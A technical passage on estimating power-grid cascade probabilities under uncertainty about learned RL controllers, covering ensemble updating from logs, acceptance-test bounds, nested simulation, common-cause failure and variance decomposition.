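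The argument for this reading is that minimising an imitation loss, with a suitable penalty on the weights, is the same as finding a peak of the posterior p(θ | D). A network's posterior can have many peaks, and separate runs usually reach different ones. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) reports that the weights of two separately trained image classifiers were almost at right angles to each other, and that the classifiers labelled many images differently despite similar accuracy. By contrast, classifiers sampled around one trained network, using several common approximations to a posterior, made predictions close to the original's. Bayes by Backprop has the same limitation, since a single bell curve per weight tends to cover one peak. An ensemble of ten separate runs therefore probably represents the range of possible policies better than ten draws from one Bayesian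 network.

An ensemble does not reproduce the probabilities of a Bayesian posterior. Under Bayes' rule, the probability of a group of similar policies depends on how well they fit the data and on their prior weight, whereas the group's share of an ensemble depends on how often training reaches it. Each member also represents a peak of the posterior by a single point, leaving out the spread around it. Policies trained on a reward have no likelihood, so the ensemble has no definite posterior to approximate.

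This failure is harmless in many cascade studies. Suppose two kinds of policy fit the operators' records, with posterior probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, but training reaches each kind half the time. The posterior probabilities are the right ones for predicting how the operators behave, but the vendor's next training run will produce each kind with probability one half. If the training recipe is known, an ensemble that varies only the seed therefore gives the right distribution over the controllers the vendor might produce, and the Bayesian posterior over weights gives the wrong one. Such an ensemble is also a good prior for the installed controller, and can be updated using that controller's own actions.

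### Updating the ensemble with a controller's log

Let the log contain the states s₁, s₂, … that the controller observed and the actions a₁, a₂, … that it took. If the controller has policy πᵢ, the probability of the log is a product over time steps of

πᵢ(aₜ | sₜ) · P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ).

The second factor describes how the grid, the weather and demand respond. It is the same for every member, so it cancels when the modeller compares them. To update the ensemble, the modeller multiplies each member's weight by the probability that the member gave to each logged action, then divides by the total so that the weights sum to one. Fort and colleagues write the same product for a classifier, with labels instead of actions and all possible network weights instead of a finite list of policies.

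Suppose three equally likely ensemble members assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 to an action, such as opening a certain line in a certain state. In the log, the controller takes this action each time the state comes up.

| Times observed | Member A (0.9) | Member B (0.5) | Member C (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.333 | 0.067 |
| 2 | 0.757 | 0.234 | 0.009 |
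| 3 | 0.853 | 0.146 | 0.001 |

The last row comes from dividing 0.9³ = 0.729, 0.5³ = 0.125 and 0.1³ = 0.001 by their sum, 0.855. If the members' cascade probabilities are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.12, the average falls from 0.05 to about 0.012. If member A had been the dangerous one, the same three observations would have raised the average.

Keeping only the most probable member of the ensemble may make safety judgments less reliable. Belzner and Gabor (2017), in *Bayesian Verification under Model Uncertainty*, tested a similar shortcut with a simulated robot whose moves failed with an unknown probability. The robot had observed ten of its own moves and had to judge whether a plan was safe enough. When the program drew the failure probability from its posterior before each simulation, its rate of wrongly accepting plans stayed within the permitted 5%, but when it used the single best estimate, the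 rate exceeded that limit.

#### Logs that contain no information

If all members give a logged action the same probability, every weight is multiplied by the same number, so the normalized weights don't change. A 30-day log of a grid agent that acts every five minutes has 8,640 entries. If the idling rule leaves the agent free to act in 12 of them, only those 12 can change the weights, and members may disagree in only three. Likewise, no log of five-job trips could distinguish between the 82 taxi policies that acted identically on them. Once the states and actions are in the log, a year without a blackout doesn't change the weights either, because the grid's response to an action does not depend on which policy chose it.

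The controller's responses to states in which the ensemble members disagree are better evidence. Thakur and colleagues used this principle in training by having their robot request another demonstration whenever its uncertainty, averaged over recent steps, rose well above the level in tasks it had already learned. A modeller could similarly ask the vendor what the controller would do in 20 emergency states chosen because the members disagree about them. The answers could tell the modeller more than a year of uneventful operation, and the vendor would not have to hand over the network.

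Large logs cause a different problem by putting nearly all the weight on one member, even if no member resembles the real controller. If one member's log-probability is higher than another's by an average of only 0.01 per decision, its weight relative to the other's grows by a factor of e¹⁰⁰ over 10,000 decisions. So the modeller should check whether the member with the most weight predicts the log well in absolute terms. If it assigns 0.9 probability to its top-ranked actions but the controller took them only 60% of the time, the ensemble needs new members, such as networks trained to imitate the log.

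#### Noise for deterministic policies

Many controllers always choose the same action in a given state. Such a policy gives that action a probability of one and every other action zero, so a single logged action that differs would permanently reduce the ensemble member's posterior probability to zero. The difference might come from a rounded measurement or a clock that was a few seconds off. The modeller therefore needs a noise model, an assumption about how often the logged action differs from the one the policy chose.

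For a choice among K actions, a simple version gives the member's own action a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε equally among the rest. With ε = 0.05 and the list of 73 switching actions that de Mol and colleagues used, the member's own action has a probability of 0.95 and each other action about 0.0007. One mismatch therefore cuts a member's weight by a factor of nearly 1,400 relative to a member that matched, a severe reduction from which the weight can still recover.

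For continuous actions, the usual choice is a bell curve centred on the member's action, and the result depends heavily on the curve's width. Suppose one member would set a generator to 100 megawatts and another to 110, and the log shows 102. With a standard deviation of 5 megawatts, the logged value is 3.3 times as likely under the first member as under the second. With a standard deviation of 1 megawatt, it is about ten trillion times as likely. The networks that Arnez and colleagues trained output a variance along with each command, which could serve as the width. But that variance describes how much the demonstrator's commands varied around the prediction, and the errors in a grid company's log may be much larger or smaller. It is safer to estimate the width from cases where the correct action is known, such as commissioning tests.

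Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that errors at different times are independent. If a faulty sensor shifts every reading for a month, the resulting errors would count as thousands of separate pieces of evidence against the right policy. The log should contain the inputs the controller received, and for an advisory agent it should record the agent's suggestions separately from the operator's actions.

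### Bounding the failure rate of one fixed policy

If the vendor lets the modeller query the controller without limit, the modeller can connect it to a simulator and measure its failures directly. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) describes an acceptance test for this situation. The vendor supplies a sealed program or an online interface that receives states and returns actions. The customer runs N independent episodes and counts the number of failures, k. An episode counts as a failure if the controller does not complete its task or exceeds a safety budget, so a controller cannot look safe by stopping early.

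From k and N, the test calculates a Clopper–Pearson upper bound. This is the failure probability at which k or fewer failures in N episodes would have a chance of exactly δ. For any higher probability, a result this good would be even less likely. With no failures, the condition is (1 − p)ᴺ = δ, which gives

p = 1 − δ^(1/N).

If 300 runs produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure probability is 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099, or about 1%. One failure in 300 runs raises it to about 1.6%. Belzner and Gabor describe the Bayesian counterpart, which starts by treating all failure probabilities as equally likely. After 300 successes, it gives almost the same 95% upper bound and a posterior mean failure probability of 0.33%.

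GS and colleagues tested 12 policies, one for each combination of four algorithms and three simulated robot tasks, with 10,000 episodes each. To pass, a policy needed an upper bound on its failure rate of at most 5% at 90% confidence, with a correction for testing several noise levels. Only two policies passed under normal conditions. A third failed in 4.60% of episodes, but its upper bound was 5.10%, so it did not pass. For one of the two that passed, adding random sensor noise scaled to 5% of each input's range raised the failure rate from 2.9% to 38.9%. A certificate therefore applies only to the conditions that the episodes represent. The episodes must also be independent, and 300 runs from the same stormy week are not independent because they share the same weather.

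The calculation also requires that every episode use the same policy. Retraining produces a new policy with its own failure probability, and none of the 300 episodes tested that policy. Suppose a training recipe produces a controller with a failure probability of 0.001 in 90% of training runs and one with 0.2 in the other 10%. A controller that completes 300 episodes without failing is almost certainly one of the safe ones, since a dangerous one would do so with a probability of about 10⁻²⁹. After retraining with a new seed, the chance of a dangerous controller is 10% again. GS and colleagues trained each of their policies with a single seed, so their results don't show how different a retrained version might be.

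Some of what the modeller learned from a log can still apply after the controller is retrained. If the log raised the weights of members trained with a high penalty for redispatch, and the vendor keeps that penalty, the next controller will probably have it too. The modeller can keep the updated weight for each recipe but should spread it evenly over that recipe's seeds again. The Clopper–Pearson bound does not carry over at all. Changing a hand-written rule or an idling threshold also creates a new policy, which requires a new test. A controller that keeps learning in service never has a fixed policy to certify.

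A vendor can also defeat the test by retraining until a network passes. A controller with a failure probability of exactly 1% has a 4.9% chance of completing 300 episodes without failure. If the vendor trains 20 such controllers, the chance that at least one passes is 63%. The customer can ask how many networks the vendor tested and divide δ by that number, which for 20 networks raises the bound from 1% to about 2%. Alternatively, the customer can run 300 new episodes on the delivered network.

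## Running a policy ensemble inside a cascade simulation

The acceptance test by GS and colleagues counts the failures of one fixed policy over many independent episodes. A cascade study with an ensemble repeats this count for each policy in the ensemble and starts each episode with random faults. The program therefore needs one loop over policies and another over episodes.

### The two loops

Engineers call this arrangement nested sampling. *An Integrated Framework for Uncertainty Quantification in High Temperature Gas Cooled Reactors* (2024) describes it for reactor simulations. The outer loop draws the epistemic quantities, and for each of those draws the inner loop samples the aleatory ones. With a learned controller, the outer loop draws the policy:

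1. Draw a policy π from the ensemble, with probability equal to its weight, and load its network together with its hand-written rules.
2. Draw a starting point, consisting of a date with its load and weather and one or more initiating faults.
3. Run the simulation from there, with π choosing the controller's action at every time step, until the outages stop or the time limit passes.
4. Record the cascade size C, the policy's label and the evaluation seed.
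5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 N times without changing π. The share of histories with C > c is the estimate of p(π).
6. Return to step 1 for the next policy.

With a small ensemble, it is better to run every member once and apply the weights afterwards than to choose members at random.

Rezaei, Hines and Eppstein (2014), in *Estimating Cascading Failure Risk with Random Chemistry*, give an example of an inner loop without a learned controller. The standard version disconnects lines at random according to their outage probabilities, runs a cascade simulator and records the lost load in megawatts. A blackout counts as large if it cuts off at least 5% of the total load. One of their test grids was a model of the Polish system with 2,383 buses. They assume that the initial outages are independent, but a storm can bring down several neighbouring lines. A modeller studying storms should draw the weather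 first and then the faults it makes likely.

Using the same N starting points for every policy makes the comparison fairer, because no policy gets easier weather than another. The simulations still diverge once two policies act differently. If the program takes all its random numbers from one list, a number used to determine whether one line trips under the first policy may be used for a different line under the second. Giving each line its own list prevents this.

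The total number of runs is the number of policies times the number of histories simulated for each, so ten policies with 10,000 histories each need 100,000 runs. A nested simulation in *Unified Framework for Hybrid Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty Propagation* (2025) used 201 values of one unknown parameter and 10,000 random samples for each value, or about two million runs.

Drawing a new policy for every history takes less computation. The share of histories with a cascade still correctly estimates the average of p(π). But each policy runs only once, so nobody can tell whether a cascade came from a bad policy or bad luck, and the between-policy variance remains unknown.

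### What the controller and the simulator exchange

In the benchmark by Marchesini and colleagues, the policy's observation at each time step includes every load, the status of every line and the time before a disconnected line may return to service. It also includes planned maintenance, but no advance notice of the random disconnections that represent bad weather, so the policy can respond to those only after they happen.

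The order of events within a simulation step affects how often a controller can act during a cascade. *Design and implementation of an environment* (Lerousseau, 2021) describes an early simulator for a competition planned by RTE. The simulator applies the action, calculates the new flows and runs a cascade routine, in which overloaded lines disconnect and may overload others. It then loads the next values of demand and generation, recalculates the flows and gives the policy a new observation. A whole cascade can therefore happen between two observations. In the simulation by Zhou and colleagues, the controller acts before every round of line trips, so it may have ten chances to stop or worsen the same cascade.

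The modeller should choose the order that fits the real controller's speed. If two policies differ only in how they respond to a cascade in progress, a simulator that never lets them act during one will give them the same p(π).

Training software also returns a reward and a flag that marks the end of the run. The test doesn't need the reward, and the modeller should switch off any learning so the weights stay fixed. Counting the flags would not give the number of cascades. In the Grid2Op setup of *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026), for example, the flag can mean either a blackout or the normal end of an episode.

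Grid2Op ends a run once any load loses its connection, so it can record that a blackout began but not how large it would have become. Measuring C requires a simulator that continues after the grid splits. Meng and colleagues built one that compares generation with load in each island and discards only the islands that cannot continue.

### Why each history keeps one policy

Each simulated history must keep the policy it started with, because a deployed controller uses the same trained policy throughout a cascade. Suppose 20% of policies always take a certain harmful action, the others never do, and a cascade needs five such actions in a row. With one draw per history, the probability of a cascade is 0.2. If the program draws a new policy at every step, all five draws must select a harmful policy, and the probability falls to 0.2⁵ = 0.00032, which is 625 times too low.

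Redrawing can also exaggerate the risk. If a single harmful action in any of five steps is enough to cause a cascade, drawing one policy per history still gives a cascade probability of 0.2, but redrawing at each step gives 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67.

The same problem arises when training agents. In *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016), an agent learns several estimates of the value of each action, and each estimate implies its own policy. In one test, the agent had to move along a chain of states to a large reward at the far end. Agents that followed one randomly chosen policy for a whole episode learned to reach the reward even on long chains, while those that picked a new policy at every step failed on long chains, presumably because they rarely kept going in one direction for long enough.

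Keeping the draw fixed also separates aleatory from epistemic uncertainty, as Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) explain in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. They used ensembles of five networks to predict how a simulated robot will move. If each predicted future uses one network throughout, the variance among futures from the same network is aleatory, and the variance between the networks' averages is epistemic. Switching networks at every step mixes the two kinds of variance.

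In their experiments, the choice made little difference to how well the robots performed. That may be because the robots replanned at every step, which left prediction errors little time to build up. A cascade simulation has no such correction, so the result gives a modeller little reason to think that redrawing is harmless there.

The program should still make some new random draws within a history. If a policy picks its actions at random, the program draws an action from that policy's probabilities at every step. In a simulation that covers several years, the program should also draw a new policy whenever the owner would retrain the controller.

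### Averages and votes

Averaging the ensemble members' actions into one controller and simulating that can give the wrong probability of a cascade. Suppose one member would raise a generator's output by 50 megawatts and another would lower it by 50. The average action leaves the generator alone, which neither member would do. If raising the output prevents a cascade and lowering it causes one, the correct probability is 0.5. Simulating the averaged controller gives either 0 or 1, depending on whether the grid survives without any action.

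Switching actions cannot be averaged, but a program can average the probabilities that the ensemble members assign to each action and sample from the resulting distribution. This is equivalent to drawing a new member at every step, so it has the same error.

Ensembles of networks that predict a system's next state have a similar problem. *HopCast* (2025) compares following individual sampled trajectories with merging all the members' predictions into a single bell curve at every step. Merging produced intervals that were too wide, while following individual trajectories gave better-calibrated uncertainty on average.

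Majority voting removes the minority policies' actions from the simulation. If two of the ten policies in an ensemble are harmful, the harmful action loses every vote by eight to two, and the simulated cascade probability is 0 instead of 0.2.

An ensemble's vote can perform better or worse than its individual policies. Osband and colleagues found that the vote of their ten policies often scored higher on Atari games than any single policy. The majority vote of the five taxi policies did worse at eight jobs than the best single policy.

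Osband and colleagues also noticed that their policies agreed at clearly crucial moments and differed at less important ones. If grid controllers did the same, the between-policy variance would be small. However, a game's crucial moments recur throughout training, while a grid's may be states that training never covered.

Combining networks is correct only if the vendor's own controller combines them, as in the design by Pochelu and colleagues. In that case, the program draws one group of networks per history.

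### Controllers at several sites

Many infrastructure networks will have more than one learned controller, and the modeller has to decide which of them share a draw. If a vendor installs copies of one trained network at ten substations, a single draw covers all ten, but if it trains a separate network for each substation, each needs its own draw. The program keeps all the draws fixed while the inner loop runs.

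Suppose a simulation has ten controllers, which are either copies of one trained network or ten independently trained networks, and each trained network is harmful with probability 0.1. The expected number of harmful controllers is one in either case. With copies, the probability of at least five harmful controllers is 0.1, because either all ten are harmful or none is. With independent networks, it is 0.0016. The probability of at least one harmful controller is 0.1 with copies and 0.65 with independent networks. Copies therefore make a cascade more likely than independent networks do if it requires several harmful controllers, but less likely if it requires only one.

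Copies of a policy have the same weights but receive different observations. *PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for power-system control, includes a task with twelve learned agents at fixed points of a 141-bus distribution network. The agents control four batteries, four solar inverters and four flexible loads. Each receives the voltages at its own and neighbouring buses, a short summary of voltages across the system, and the state of its device.

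If four batteries in such a network ran copies of one policy, they would often act differently because their local conditions differ. A disturbance that lowered the voltage everywhere would make their observations more alike, and they might all make the same mistake at once. The program should therefore use the same policy at all four sites but calculate each action from that site's observation.

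Each draw from the ensemble should select a whole team of agents that trained together. All twelve agents in this task receive the same reward, so each one learns to act alongside the others. Combining a battery agent from one training run with an inverter agent from another would create a team that no vendor had trained.

For independent sites, the program should draw ensemble members with replacement, so that two sites can receive the same one. If one of ten members is harmful and every site gets a different member, each simulation contains exactly one harmful controller, even though independent sites could have several.

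### Common-cause failure

Reliability engineers use the term common-cause failure when a shared cause, such as a design error or poor maintenance, makes several components fail at once. In the beta-factor model, a share β of each component's failures comes from causes that disable the whole group, and the rest are independent. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026) gives generic β values of about 1% to 10%. The alpha-factor model is more detailed. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) defines the model's parameter αⱼ as the share of failures that involve exactly j components.

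The generic values of β are a poor guide to copies of a neural network. Two copies of a deterministic policy always choose the same action when they receive the same observation, so β is effectively 100% for errors in the policy itself. Two pumps of the same design, by contrast, can wear out at different times.

Separately trained controllers can still be partly alike. The table compares four arrangements of ten controllers, each harmful with probability 0.1. Under "common fault", β is 10%, so with probability 0.01 one fault makes all ten harmful. Otherwise each is harmful independently with probability 0.091. Under "shared recipe", the vendor trains all ten with one recipe but different seeds. The modeller does not know what share of that recipe's networks are harmful, and represents the share with a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 9, which has a mean of 0.1.

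| Arrangement | At least one harmful | At least five harmful | All ten harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one network | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Independent networks | 0.65 | 0.0016 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Common fault | 0.62 | 0.011 | 0.010 |
| Shared recipe | 0.53 | 0.022 | 0.00001 |

Even a β of 10% makes five or more harmful controllers nearly seven times as likely as they would be with independent networks. Knowing how often two controllers fail together is not enough to estimate how often most of them do. For any two given controllers, the probability that both are harmful is 0.018 under both "common fault" and "shared recipe", but the probability that all ten are harmful is about 900 times as high with a common fault. Lagos and Ávila point out more generally that failure models that match on every pair of components can differ on large simultaneous failures.

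Common-cause models also treat a component as either working or failed, whereas a policy may be harmful in only a few grid states. Lagos and Ávila further assume that any five components are as likely to fail together as any other five. But neighbouring substations may have the same vendor and face the same storm, which makes some combinations much more likely to fail together. A simulation that runs a policy at every site needs neither simplification.

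### Mixed vendors

Buying from two vendors can raise or lower the risk of a cascade, depending on how many harmful controllers it takes to cause one. Suppose two vendors train their networks independently, each network has a 0.1 probability of being harmful, and each vendor installs copies of its network at five of ten sites. The probability of at least five harmful controllers is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, because either vendor's five are enough. It would be 0.1 if one vendor supplied all ten sites. If a cascade takes six harmful controllers, both networks must be harmful, so adding the second vendor reduces the probability from 0.1 to 0.01.

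Different vendors are not always independent, because they may train in the same simulator, use the same public load records or start from the same pretrained network. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission deals with a similar question for backup generators and pumps. Its *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures* notes that a different manufacturer does not necessarily mean a different design. It recommends putting redundant components in one common-cause group if analysts use the same reliability data for them, even if their manufacturers differ.

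The NRC report also describes a 1998 event at one reactor in which the packing failed on both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps, which contained similar parts. Two vendors' controllers could likewise share a defect from the same training simulator even if their networks differ.

*Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), which covers digital control systems in nuclear plants, lets a component belong to several groups, each with its own β. Suppose a controller is harmful with probability 0.1, and β is 50% for its vendor's network and 20% for the simulator that both vendors use. The network then accounts for 0.05 of the probability, the simulator for 0.02, and causes at that site, such as wrong local settings, for the remaining 0.03. The NRC warns that overlapping groups can count the same failures twice. This example avoids that by dividing a single total among the groups.

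A policy ensemble can represent the same overlap without β. The program first draws what the vendors share, such as the simulator's settings, and then each vendor's recipe. It then draws one trained network per vendor if the vendor installs copies, or one per site if it doesn't. This requires networks trained under every shared condition. With three possible simulator settings, two vendors with one recipe each, and ten seeds, the modeller needs 60 training runs. If the program ignored the shared settings and drew each vendor's network separately, it would usually underestimate the chance that both vendors' controllers are harmful.

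### Existing cascade studies

No published cascade study appears to sample trained policies in this way. The procedure combines established parts, namely nested sampling, random initial outages, one ensemble member per episode and common-cause groups, but nobody seems to have tested them together on a grid.

Cascade studies with a learned controller, such as those by Zhou and colleagues and Meng and colleagues, generally use one trained policy per grid. *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) tests one agent against the loss of two or three lines. *Counterfactual Action-Conditioned Graph Prediction for Cascading-Failure Mitigation in Power Systems* (2026) starts several simulations from the same post-fault state, each with a different first action. The controller takes no further action, so the results compare single actions, not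 whole policies.

López (2026) comes closer in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control*, a paper on wireless networks. The paper defines a failure probability p(u) for each fixed policy u and compares candidate policies, but does not assign probabilities to the candidates. Adding those probabilities would turn the comparison into an outer loop.

Some grid-control benchmarks already train several networks, but they test them on too few episodes to estimate the probability of rare cascades. Pan and colleagues used five training seeds and tested each network on 10 to 50 episodes. Even 50 episodes without a failure rule out only failure probabilities above about 6%, at 95% confidence.

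de Mol and colleagues show results for individual seeds, but one of their methods was so slow that only two of ten training runs finished on the 14-bus grid with a simulated opponent. An ensemble made from the runs that happen to finish could be biased. The slow part of this method was simulating every possible action. If it does so only when a line is near its limit, the runs that finish first may be the ones that met the fewest emergencies.

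Such studies are probably rare in part because they require so much computation. Pan and colleagues cite roughly 120,000 processor hours for training and testing the baseline agents in MARL2Grid-TR. PowerZooJax runs both training and simulation on a graphics processor, which is much faster and would shorten both loops. However, none of its five tasks follows a cascade of line outages.

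## Calculating the cascade probability and its uncertainty

For each policy, the nested simulation gives the share of histories that ended in a large cascade. In a made-up ensemble of ten policies with 1,000 histories each, the policies caused 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 17 and 66 large cascades, for a total of 100 in 10,000 histories, or 1%. The precision of this estimate depends much more on the differences between the policies than on the number of histories.

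### Splitting the variance

Let Y be 1 if an event causes a cascade above the chosen size and 0 if it does not. For a given policy, Y has mean p(π) and variance p(π)(1 − p(π)). Averaging over the policy distribution gives the overall cascade probability,

m = E[p(π)].

The estimate of m is the average of the observed rates, weighted if the policies have unequal weights. The law of total variance then splits the variance of a single outcome into two parts:

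Var(Y) = Var(p(π)) + E[p(π)(1 − p(π))] = B + W.

B is the between-policy variance, E[p²] − m², and W is the average within-policy variance, m − E[p²]. Their sum is m(1 − m), so the mean m fixes the total variance, and differences between policies affect only how that total is divided between B and W.

The five taxi policies behaved identically on five-job trips but not on longer ones. For seven-job trips, Gross and colleagues calculated success probabilities of 0, 1, 0, 0.176 and 0.94. The mean is 0.423, so the total variance is 0.244. B is 0.204 and W is 0.040, so about 83% of the variance in outcomes comes from which policy was drawn. None of the spread is sampling error, but the five policies are not a random sample, so the 83% is only an illustration.

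The share B/(B + W) is also the correlation between two runs that use the same policy. A taxi picked at random from the five has a 0.42 chance of completing a seven-job trip. If it does, its chance of completing the next one is E[p²]/m, or 0.90.

For rare events, the share can be small even when the policies differ widely. Suppose that m is 0.01 and that p(π) has a standard deviation of 0.02 across policies, roughly as in the ten-policy example. B is then 0.0004 and the total variance is 0.0099, so the choice of policy accounts for only 4% of the variance. But after one cascade, the chance that the same controller causes another in the next event is 0.05, five times m. Comparing the between-policy standard deviation with the mean is therefore more informative when cascades are rare.

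### The error from pooling

A modeller might pool all 10,000 histories and apply the usual formula for a proportion, √(m(1 − m)/10,000), which gives a standard error of 0.001. This treats the histories as independent, but every group of 1,000 shares one policy. With M policies and N histories each, the correct standard error is

√(B/M + W/(MN)).

Here B/M is 0.00004 and W/(MN) is about 0.000001, so the standard error is 0.0064, more than six times the pooled figure. The 10,000 histories estimate the mean about as precisely as 240 histories would if each used a freshly trained policy.

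More histories per policy would hardly reduce the standard error, which would still be 0.0063 with an unlimited number. Cutting the number from 1,000 to 100 raises it only to 0.0070. Reducing the standard error to 0.001, the value the pooled formula gives, would take about 410 policies.

Instead of estimating B and W separately, the modeller can divide the standard deviation of the ten observed rates by √10. The observed rates already contain both kinds of variation, so the result needs no adjustment. For the counts above, this also gives 0.0064.

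Two features of an ensemble can make this figure too small. The first is a shared training recipe. Suppose the ten policies come from two recipes with five seeds each, and half of B comes from the recipe. That half then shrinks with the number of recipes, not the number of policies, so the standard error is 0.011.

The other is a shared set of storms, which makes comparisons between policies fairer but exposes all of them to the same lucky or unlucky draw. *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) derives the equivalent term for agents tested on shared maps. The term shrinks as the number of maps grows, regardless of the number of seeds, and it cancels when agents are only compared with each other. In the cascade example, sharing 1,000 starting points could raise the standard error to at most 0.0070.

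With a mean of 0.01 and a standard error of 0.0064, the textbook 95% interval for ten policies runs from about −0.004 to 0.024, which includes impossible negative probabilities. Resampling whole policies with replacement avoids negative limits, but it cannot add a dangerous policy that none of the ten training runs produced. Suppose 80% of policies never cause a cascade and 20% do so with probability 0.05. The mean and standard deviation are again 0.01 and 0.02, and an ensemble of ten has an 11% chance of containing only safe policies. In that case, the modeller would report a cascade probability of zero with a standard error of zero.

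### Input uncertainty

Operations researchers have worked on the same problem since the 1990s under the name input uncertainty. To simulate a queue, analysts fit probability distributions for arrivals and service times to limited data. Song, Nelson and Pegden (2014), in *Advanced Tutorial*, define input uncertainty as the variance in the simulation's expected output that comes from estimating those distributions. If a trained policy replaces a fitted distribution, this variance becomes the between-policy variance.

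They illustrate it with a fast-food chain that wanted remote agents to take drive-through orders and greet customers in less than 1.5 seconds on average. A thousand simulation runs with four agents gave a mean wait of 0.99 seconds, with a 95% interval of ±0.04, so four agents looked sufficient. The analysts then resampled the original data 80 times, refitted the distributions each time and ran 125 simulations per refit. The standard deviation due to the inputs was 17.5 times the simulation's own standard error, compared with about 6.5 times in the cascade example. The widened interval ran from 0.36 to 1.62 seconds, which includes the 1.5-second limit.

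Song and colleagues also found that 91% of the uncertainty came from the times that agents took to handle an order. The chain had recorded only 150 of these times, so the obvious remedy was to record more. A cascade modeller can trace uncertainty in a similar way by comparing the spread between recipes with the spread between seeds. If most of the spread comes from the redispatch penalty, for example, asking the vendor about the penalty could remove that part of the uncertainty.

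The analogy fails as the amount of data grows. Lam and Qian note in *Subsampling to Enhance Efficiency in Input Uncertainty Quantification* that input variance is typically inversely proportional to the amount of data. The spread between training seeds need not shrink with more data, because many networks still fit the data equally well and the seed determines which one training produces.

*Quantifying and Attributing Submodel Uncertainty in Stochastic Simulation Models and Digital Twins* (Ghasemloo, Eckman and Li, 2026) extends the framework to any learned component of a simulation. In one example, reinforcement learning agents schedule a factory, and the modeller cannot access their policies and has to imitate them from recorded decisions. A grid modeller whose vendor keeps the network private is in a similar position. The paper's variance formula has the same two terms as the one above.

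### Removing simulation noise from the spread

The shortcut for the standard error needs no correction for noise, but an estimate of B does, because even ten copies of one policy would produce different cascade counts by chance. The variance of the observed rates, s², has expected value B + W/N. Zhang and Chen (2026) prove the general result in *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation*, where the raw variance is too large by exactly the within-scenario variance divided by the number of runs per scenario.

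The remedy is to subtract an estimate of the excess. For cascade counts,

B̂ = s² − average of p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ)/(N − 1),

where p̂ᵢ is the observed rate of policy i. Lam and Qian give the same correction for simulations in general, and Sun, Apley and Staum (2011), in *Efficient Nested Simulation for Estimating the Variance of a Conditional Expectation*, showed that this type of estimator is unbiased under mild conditions.

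For the ten-policy example, s² is 0.000414 and the correction is 0.0000095, so the estimated standard deviation of p(π) falls only from 0.0203 to 0.0201. The correction matters much more with short tests. With 10 histories per policy, the observed rates would have a standard deviation of about 0.037 when the true standard deviation is 0.02. An interval taken directly from the percentiles of these rates would be too wide. *Input Uncertainty in Stochastic Simulation* (Barton, Lam and Song, 2022) also describes this problem. The estimate B̂ can be negative if the observed rates happen to lie close together. Reveron-Fonseca reports negative estimates as zero, which is sensible as long as nobody takes a zero as proof that the policies are equally safe.

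Sorting policies into "safe" and "unsafe" before analysing them can make the noise much worse. Reveron-Fonseca trained two types of network on a small grid-world task with 30 seeds each, then replayed every saved network three times with new random numbers. About ten seeds per type were enough to detect a ten-point difference in final success rates. Using a yes-or-no verdict on whether each agent had learned the task would have required about a hundred seeds per type, because 76% of the variation in the verdicts was evaluation noise. An agent near the pass mark could pass one test and fail the next with the same weights. A cascade study should therefore keep each policy's count and apply any safety threshold at the end.

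### Fitting a beta-binomial model

The mean and B do not describe the whole policy distribution. A common way to fill in the rest is to assume that p(π) follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. The number of cascades k in N independent histories then follows the beta-binomial distribution,

P(k) = C(N, k) · β(a + k, b + N − k)/β(a, b),

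where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k histories from N and β(a, b) is the integral of x^(a−1)(1 − x)^(b−1) from 0 to 1. The model handles simulation noise automatically, since it describes the counts and not the unknown probabilities behind them.

The quickest fit matches the mean and the corrected variance. A beta distribution has mean a/(a + b) and variance m(1 − m)/(a + b + 1), so

a + b = m(1 − m)/B − 1.

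With m = 0.01 and B = 0.0004, a + b is 23.75, so a is about 0.24 and b is about 23.5. The fitted curve is very skewed. About 45% of policies have a cascade probability below 0.001, and three quarters are below the mean. Only 5% are above 0.05, and 1% are above 0.1. A maximum-likelihood fit, which chooses the a and b that make the ten observed counts most probable, gives a value of about 0.3 for a and a standard deviation of about 0.018.

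The model also improves the estimates for individual policies. If a policy causes k cascades in N histories, its expected cascade probability is (a + k)/(a + b + N). Three of the ten policies caused no cascades in 1,000 histories, and the formula gives each a probability of 0.0002 instead of zero.

The same formula applies to a real controller when the modeller knows only how many cascades it has caused, though a log of its states and actions would be better evidence. After 100 comparable events without a cascade, the controller's expected cascade probability falls from 0.01 to 0.0019.

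The beta shape is an assumption, and ten policies can test it only crudely. In the fitted beta distribution, one policy in a hundred has a cascade probability above 0.1, whereas no policy does in the two-type distribution described earlier, which has the same mean and standard deviation. Counts such as 3, 7 and 17 rule out the two-type distribution, but an ensemble of ten cannot establish how often policies worse than its worst member occur.

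Even B is very uncertain when the distribution is skewed. Zhang and Chen show that with enough runs per scenario, the standard error of the estimated variance is about B√((κ − 1)/M), where the kurtosis κ measures how heavy the tails are. For a bell curve, κ is 3, so ten policies give a standard error of 45% of B. For the fitted beta distribution, κ is about 24 and the standard error rises to 150% of B. Most ensembles of ten will contain no very dangerous policy, so they will underestimate both the mean and the spread.

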